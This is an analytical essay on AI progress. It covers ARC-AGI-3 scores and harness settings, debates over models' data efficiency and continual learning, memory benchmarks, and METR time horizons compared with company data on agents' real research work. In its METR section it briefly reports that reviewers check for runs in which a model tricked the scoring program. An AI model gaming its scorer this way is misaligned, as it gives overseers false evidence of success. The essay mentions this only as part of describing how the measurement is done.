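*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) promised that the third version would give the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn through action. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 as a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that untrained people had solved all 135 games, although not every person solved every game. It also reports that a model's score on each level is the number of human actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore scores only 1%, but thinking between moves does not lower the score.

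The best model scored 0.37% at the launch, and GPT-5.5 later scored only 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, which the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with every other model. Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in September.

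Part of the later rise depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and OpenAI complained that Sol was losing its reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI measured 38.3% with two settings switched on, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises older material. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if companies hadn't developed them for the test and anyone could use them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains that it now publishes both kinds of score.

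| Model, in order of result | Standard harness | Provider's own context management | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

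On October 28, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two figures for Astra.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Its best score on the standard harness, at maximum effort, was 34 points lower. Keeping track of earlier moves evidently mattered more than thinking harder about the next one, which is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% seems the fairer number to compare with people's scores, because human players also remember what they were just thinking. OpenAI's settings contain no knowledge of the games, unlike the harness that researchers built by hand for Opus 4.6. With that harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

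After the rise, these games no longer give much support to the argument, made in March, that models can't learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is an easier standard than the one used at launch, which was the second-best of ten first-time players.

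It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were. Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format was public, so their makers could have trained them on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller gain for Opus 5 on those games. On one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that Opus 5 was trained on similar games, although Ning can't tell what data Anthropic used.

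The score also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition counts. It includes every move Astra makes in the game, but not the trillions of tokens it was trained on beforehand. Astra's result shows that a model can learn something new very efficiently after that training, but not that the training itself has become more efficient. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world mostly lacks.

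### From the gap to a late date

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that models lack something basic. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He likened models to the first student, but with even more practice, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

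This would explain why a model can do very well on a hard test but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first. Sutskever expected present methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Making models bigger would be the simplest remedy, since larger models do learn more from each token. Patel argues that this can't close the gap, using a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to predict a language model's error from its size and its data:

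error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from it having too little data. When developers divide a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big for the same total error. Because the data term changes slowly with D, developers could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, but people need at least thousands of times less data than models do. If the formula holds, making the present kind of model larger will never let it learn from as little data as a person does, and doing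 so will require a new invention.

LeCun also thinks a new invention is needed, but for a different reason. A language model predicts the next word, and he argues that the same approach fails for video. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict every pixel that will come into view, so a model trying to do so will produce a blurry average. His alternative, called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), first turns each scene into an abstract description and then predicts the next description. It can leave out the pattern of the carpet and still predict that a ball will roll off the table.

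The two arguments partly conflict. Sutskever thinks people have a better way of learning from limited data, but if LeCun's byte count is right, children have plenty of data and machines have had the wrong kind. Both arguments claim that strong AI requires a discovery, and nobody can schedule one. That doesn't necessarily mean a long timeline, as the lower end of Sutskever's range shows.

### Does a machine have to learn as people do?

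The comparison may leave out most of a person's training, because evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts from random numbers. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes, so people can't have inherited anything like a trained model. He thinks it more likely that evolution produced good rules for learning. Sutskever accepts that people may inherit a great deal for seeing and moving, which their ancestors needed. But their ancestors didn't write software, and people still learn to write it faster than models do, which suggests to him that people are better learners. If he and Patel are right, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but engineers still have to make models learn as efficiently.

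Another objection is that a human lesson should be compared with what a model learns from its prompt, not with training. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are further evidence of this kind of learning, and stronger evidence against Sutskever's claim than anything available when he made it. But what a model learns this way is normally lost when the session ends. Patel says companies also still pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grade answers. That industry earns billions of dollars a year, and companies would probably not spend so much if a good prompt were enough.

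Models' inefficient learning may not matter much, because a company can train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public project on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but training a model that way can be profitable. This works well for common tasks. Patel doubts that it works for jobs in which people constantly meet problems unlike anything in the training data, and he counts software engineering among them. Strong AI would have to do nearly all of those jobs too.

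Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that today's methods don't have to master every job, only produce an AI that is very good at AI research. That AI could then find a learning method that needs little data. For someone who accepts this, the fact that language models need far more data than children adds little to the expected wait for strong AI. The argument fails if AI research is one of the jobs that inefficient learners can't master, because people would then have to find the better method first.

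## Learning on the job and learning without clear feedback

A model that needed trillions of words to become competent could still do a job well if it kept learning while doing it. Current models mostly don't. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, and the company then freezes them and serves the same ones to every customer.

Suppose a model spends a day working on a firm's invoices and works out that one supplier tends to bill twice and that the finance director hates abbreviations. This information is in its context, the text it can read while it works. The context is lost when the session ends, so the next morning the model has the same weights as before, plus any notes that it or its user wrote. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that a deployed agent is in practice no more capable on its last day than on its first.

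Continual learning means keeping and building on what one learns on the job, without losing earlier abilities. A new employee does this without anyone arranging it. In her first week she asks where things are. After six months she knows which customers need a phone call and what her manager will reject, and she can still do everything she could when she arrived.

### Patel's argument about employees

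Patel centred a June 2025 essay on this comparison (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do small jobs for his show, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him that they stayed at five. When he wrote an essay with a model, the model's first paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. Its next suggestions were better because it could read his corrections, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

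His argument has four premises:

1. Employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.
2. Models don't keep what they learn on a job.
3. Better written instructions can't make up for this. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and hands the next pupil a page of advice.
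4. Nobody has an obvious way to add continual learning to present models, so it will probably take years.

He concluded that models would take over many separate tasks but few whole jobs. If progress had stopped that June, he would have expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He was therefore arguing for a delay, but his forecast was still only seven years away.

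Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected things to "go crazy" at about the same time but disputed the first premise. He thought models usually failed at useful work for simpler reasons. At programming, they couldn't yet match a person given three hours, and people learn little on the job in that time. His argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because coding agents have become much better at long tasks, and a lack of memory probably explains more of their remaining failures.

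*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) adds a further argument. Companies were paying for practice environments in which models rehearsed skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models would soon learn such skills on their own, the rehearsal was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI wasn't imminent. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expects to solve continual learning in two years may still want a model that can use Excel this year.

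### What notes and long contexts achieve

The simplest remedy is to save more text and leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can give the model a longer context, so that it rereads its history before each task, or a memory file, where it records lessons to look up later. Even highly capable models need this kind of help. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored zero without memory on tasks that depended on earlier sessions.

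*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain from experience in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have deliberately obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that remembers what the tables contain should improve over time. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

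The researchers compared each system's scores with its past experience and without it, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the experience had produced:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system also achieved about 25% of its possible gain.

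| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises a long history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
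| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues emphasise that rereading everything beat the purpose-built memory systems, although Mem0 matched it on this measure. A common failure was for an agent to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. Rereading everything was tested on sequences of tens of problems, but six months of office work contains far more than will fit in a context window.

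A system therefore has to choose what to keep, and models do this badly. In *DyadMem* (2026), which tests agents' memory of working with users, models answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly when the researchers gave them the right memories. When the models had to build and update the memories themselves, proprietary models averaged 57% and open ones 48%. Some memory methods in *Memory as Belief* (2026) did worse than no memory. A good method can still help a strong model. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion by 9.5 percentage points with 191 guidelines drawn from its own history.

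The most realistic test so far is *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026). Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job. In one series, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old processor design. It lists the bug fixes in newer versions, measures one of the bugs, adapts a fix, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier findings. Given feedback and a second try whenever it failed, Opus 5 passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 28 of the 120 series. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

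That score is hard to interpret as a measure of learning. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 items on average, before it sees the next assignment. The researchers also did not run the same agents with their memories wiped between tasks, a comparison they acknowledge would be needed to isolate the effect of retained knowledge.

Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a memory system, did make such a comparison. Their agent handled 97 requests from simulated bank customers four times each and wrote itself a rule after every attempt. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct steps after a failure. But the agent was repeating the same requests, and even when it saw the correct steps, it solved only 22 of the 84 that the agent without memory never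 solved. Notes help more than Patel's saxophone lesson suggests, but these results fall far short of what an employee learns in six months on the job.

### Why new training overwrites old abilities

The more thorough remedy is to store what the model learns in its weights. But a neural network uses the same weights for many things, so adjusting them to teach it one fact also changes its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting.

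Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a language model forgets when it learns new facts. They taught a small model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then gave it a different question-answering test. Its score on that test fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and by 71% after LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights.

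They then replaced one layer of the model with a memory, a table of a million slots of which the model reads only a few for each token. For each new fact, they changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores on this formula:

score = (slot's share of reads for this fact) × log(1,001 / (1 + number of background batches that read the slot))

The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary text. If the model read a slot on 900 of those batches, the logarithm is about 0.1, and if it read the slot on only 4, the logarithm is about 5.3. When the model uses two such slots equally for a new fact, the rarely used one scores about 50 times as high, so the fact goes mostly into slots that little else depends on. With this method, the score on the other test fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

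A later re-implementation, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, reports a gain of 2.5 points on a medical exam, while two measures of older abilities stayed within about one point of their starting values. But both results come from models far smaller than commercial ones, and both mostly concern facts, whereas much of what an employee learns is skill and habit.

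How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, a model copies answers that someone else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting and traced the difference to the use of the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers the compatible explanation that reinforcement learning improves the new skill while changing the model's overall behaviour much less.

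Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to get this benefit from an expert's examples, without a reward. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the example. The student writes its own answer and learns to make it more like what the teacher would have written. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

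None of this yet happens while the model is working. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) came closer in *CLaaS*, with a system that updates an agent's weights while people are using it. The agent forgot less than one that kept its experience in context, and was better at applying what it had learned to later situations, but they tested it on only one task. Test-time training goes further by making updates part of how the model runs. The model trains on the text it is reading and adjusts some of its weights as it reads. This is continual learning only if the changes outlast the session. Asawa and colleagues tested neither kind of method, so their results don't show whether changing the weights would work better than a long context.

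Learning on the job also faces practical obstacles. Tablan and colleagues point out that each update to the weights requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. A company that updated a separate copy for every customer every night would have to check a great many models.

### When nobody can mark the work

Even with a perfect way of storing what it learned, a model would still need feedback on which of its actions were worth repeating. Reinforcement learning provides this feedback best when a program can check the result, a setup researchers call a verifiable reward. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, the program compares each answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Software tests serve the same purpose for code.

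A model gets less feedback to learn from when each attempt takes longer to check. If an attempt takes a minute, one copy of the model can get feedback 1,440 times a day. Patel gives the example of office work on a computer that takes two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so one copy can get feedback only 12 times a day. A company can run thousands of copies in a simulated office, but Fallah and colleagues note that an agent in the real world gets only one attempt at each situation, because nobody can reset the world afterwards. Also, no program can judge whether an edited video suits Patel's audience.

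The views of Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's co-lead, fit this pattern. In remarks from May 2026 that The Decoder reported, he said that current models still can't learn from experience. He considered them strong at code and mathematics, the two subjects with the best automatic checks, and thought their reasoning was becoming more general. He is well placed to know, and he had no commercial reason to invent a weakness in his own product, but he didn't estimate how long that weakness would take to fix.

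People often get by without clear feedback because they can judge their own work. Greenblatt thinks that most learning on the job consists of noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge themselves less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree, and models are improving at both. The self-judgement has to be very reliable, though, because a model that trains on its own judgements will also get better at whatever it wrongly approves of.

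In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with Patel, Sutton described an older technique for learning when feedback is slow. In temporal-difference learning, a program keeps an estimate of how likely it is to reach its goal and learns from changes in that estimate. Suppose a chess program's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after it takes a piece. That increase rewards the move immediately, before the game ends. Sutton thinks someone building a company over ten years learns the same way. But the method only works as well as the estimate, and nobody can start enough companies to improve theirs the way a chess program does over millions of games.

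### Sutton's case against imitation

Sutton doesn't think language models are the right place to add any of this. His argument in the interview runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning from experience means acting, seeing what happens and changing as a result.
2. Language models learn from examples of what people wrote, so they can predict what a person would say but not what the world will do.
3. Without a goal, nothing a system does is right or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from. Predicting text isn't a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world.
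4. The world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn during use.

He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, much as general methods overtook hand-built knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*.

Patel objected that people also learn by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no one could work it out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Strong AI has to do the intellectual work of people, which squirrels don't do, though Sutton may be right about intelligence in general.

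The second premise is true of a model's weights but not of its behavior within a session. When a move in an ARC-AGI-3 game has an unexpected result, a good model changes its plan. Sutton would want the surprise to change the system lastingly, so the dispute is again about continual learning.

His third premise fits the first stage of training much better than the later ones. Companies start with imitation and then train the model by reward. Patel argued that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton replied that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Coding agents fall somewhere in between, because running a program shows the agent what it actually does, even if the model predicted something else.

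Patel accepts the fourth premise. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still worth using. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along Sutton's lines. Sutton gives good reasons for adding something to imitation but weaker ones for starting again from nothing, which would delay strong AI the most. His main evidence for starting again is that researchers who began with human knowledge have always become stuck with it, and he admits he is speculating about why.

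### Could automated research supply the missing ability?

Kokotajlo gave the strongest reply to Patel's fourth premise, though he agreed with most of the June 2025 essay. Their one serious disagreement was about when AI would learn on the job as people do. Patel gave even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's reason resembles Forethought's argument about data. He expects that once AI programs better than people do, it will speed up the search for better learning methods. An idea that would otherwise have arrived in 2032 could then arrive within the same year. *AI 2027* imagines a crude version first, in which a company fine-tunes its model on new experience every week and later every day, until AI researchers find something better.

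AI research is unusually well suited to models that can't learn on the job. Much of it is programming, and many experiments produce a numerical result that a program can read. An AI company also owns its model, so it can train the next version on its own records, while an ordinary firm has to use the model it is given. The speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic suggests that AI can already accelerate research considerably without human-like continual learning.

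The weak point is the part of research that no program can grade. Somebody has to decide which of a hundred ideas should get the next three months and most of the computers, and the results that show whether they chose well come late and are often unclear. METR's findings on judgement, also from November 2026, are relevant here. Continual learning is hard to study for the same reason. To test whether a method works over six months of varied work, researchers have to put a model through something like six months of varied work, and even if they speed it up, this will take much longer than checking a proof.

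Greenblatt still expects full automation of AI research to come before models can learn from as little experience as the best human learners. But he points out that if someone found a method that efficient, and it needed no more computing than a brain does, the computers for vastly superhuman AI would already exist. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes.

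Patel drew a similar conclusion in June 2025, reasoning that copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned. By December he expected the change to be more gradual. He thought a lab would probably release something in 2026 that it called continual learning, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He therefore no longer expected whichever company made progress first to get far ahead of its rivals.

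## Test results and real work as measures of progress

Patel's estimate that human-level learning on the job is 5 to 10 years away and Kokotajlo's earlier date are both informed guesses. Forecasters who want firmer evidence usually use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled every few months for several years. But in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their models handle work from their own staff, and the models look much weaker by that measure.

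### How METR computes a time horizon

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, models knew a great deal but couldn't reliably do even simple office work on a computer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put this down mainly to trouble with stringing many actions together, and less to a lack of skill at the single steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

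1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Each model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's estimated chance of success at any task length.

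The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because k is small. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about eleven times shorter. This makes k roughly 0.58, so doubling the length of a task lowers the model's odds of success by only about a third. The model fails at some short tasks and manages some very long ones, so tasks must be much shorter before it succeeds four times out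 of five. If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be almost two and a half hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 95% gives a time horizon of about two minutes, though the curve is unreliable that far out.

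A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster, so a time horizon is not the length of time that a model works on its own. A long list of small jobs does not count as a long task either, so METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### A rising line with few long tasks under it

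In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. On the new collection, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

In January of that year, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. About five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she didn't take this estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but that her forecast had been too cautious. By May the best model had reached 16 hours, and METR considered its measurements above that level unreliable.

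METR's test had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out.

Task length in minutes may not be an even scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise. Some of the growth after GPT-4 required little improvement for this reason. Above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily again,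 so this doesn't explain the fast growth since then.

A more serious complaint is that the tasks don't resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the model to conserve resources, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR has measured some of the effects of these differences. Agents do worse on its messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR grades the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

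### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded on November 20 with a new set of measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities AI research needs are growing fast, but that measuring them is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

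The exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check. Citing the update, the philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024 (Williams, 2026). At that rate, it grows by a factor of 8 to 16 in a year.

METR also tested models on two kinds of work that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs much as they might a colleague's. AI research needs this skill because a team that measures the wrong thing can spend months improving it. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

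Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Further down, the same article reports a milder verdict, that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The milder verdict seems safer to rely on. It puts models behind a competent researcher but shows them improving at a task that can't be scored automatically, which counts against the view that only checkable skills improve. But Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to stay hard to establish, since two grades a year apart can't show whether the next step will take six months or six years. Kapoor, who sees AI as a normal technology, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

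### What the companies recorded

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) tries to measure how often agents succeed at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. An automated classifier reviewed the agents' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

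In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the rest of the report, since an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task can still fail at most tasks half that long.

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November, with a longer series and a changed method. From March to October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half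 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly, even though such rates seem poor. When a survey asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A person can start ten agents, throw away five results and still benefit if the failures are easy to spot. They aren't always easy to spot, and TechRadar notes that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

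Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covered only one period. Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares test results with figures from real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

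Naam needed 80% benchmark horizons for models that METR hadn't measured, so he estimated them using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The estimates were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's real 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the scenario predicted, so the gap was widening.

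He raised OpenAI's figure before comparing it, because some failures weren't the agent's fault. Researchers had sometimes asked for something ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes a tool had broken. Suppose, for example, that agents complete 72 of every 100 requests of a certain length, and that nobody could have completed 10 of the 28 they failed. The agents then succeeded at 72 of the 90 possible requests, or 80%, so that length becomes the 80% horizon.

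OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If a curve of METR's kind passes through the two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric middle (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes), it gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
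| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon would need about 19 months to double. The 80% values are uncertain because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest task in the table, and the exact match with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the pattern agrees with his, in that agents have become much better at occasionally finishing long jobs but not much more dependable on short ones. Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on METR's own tests, where it set a record for the 50% horizon but had an 80% horizon no better than that of older models.

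### How much of the gap is real?

A large part of the factor of 33 may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR's workers are skilled but new to each task, so they need time to get oriented. A specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, 16 of their minutes could correspond to as many as 160 of METR's. The gap would then shrink to about three times for OpenAI and four for Google, equivalent to five to eight months of progress at METR's rate. However, ten times is the top of the range, and nobody seems to have timed both kinds of worker on OpenAI's actual requests.

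Unclear requests could matter a great deal too, because an agent can fail at no more than 20% of requests and still meet an 80% threshold. Suppose 15 of every 100 requests are hopeless. The agent then has to complete 80 of the other 85, or 94%. On the Opus 4.5 curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about two and a half, but the 50% horizon only from 289 minutes to about 157. Naam has already adjusted for hopeless requests, and says his conclusions hold despite the uncertainty about how many there were. But the 80% horizon is so sensitive that a modest error in that number would change the 33 considerably. Such an error wouldn't do much to explain the slow growth, because a constant share of hopeless requests lowers both the March and October figures.

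Growth could also look slow because the requests changed. OpenAI found that its researchers handed over higher-level work as the year went on. If the two-hour jobs of October were harder than those of March, the same success rate would hide some improvement.

The definition of success probably works in Naam's favour. METR's automated tests will pass code that a colleague would send back, and METR's own grading of whole pieces of work suggests that this happens often. Some of the gap therefore exists because the benchmark counts inadequate work as success. OpenAI's classifier also has a weakness. The September results left out sessions whose outcome it couldn't determine, and it is hard to say whether those went better or worse than the rest.

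Given these replies, the factor of 33 is a poor estimate of how far METR's figures overstate ability. The replies are weaker objections to the finding that dependable performance on real work has improved slowly, though that finding covers only a few months at one company.

### The proofs of 2026

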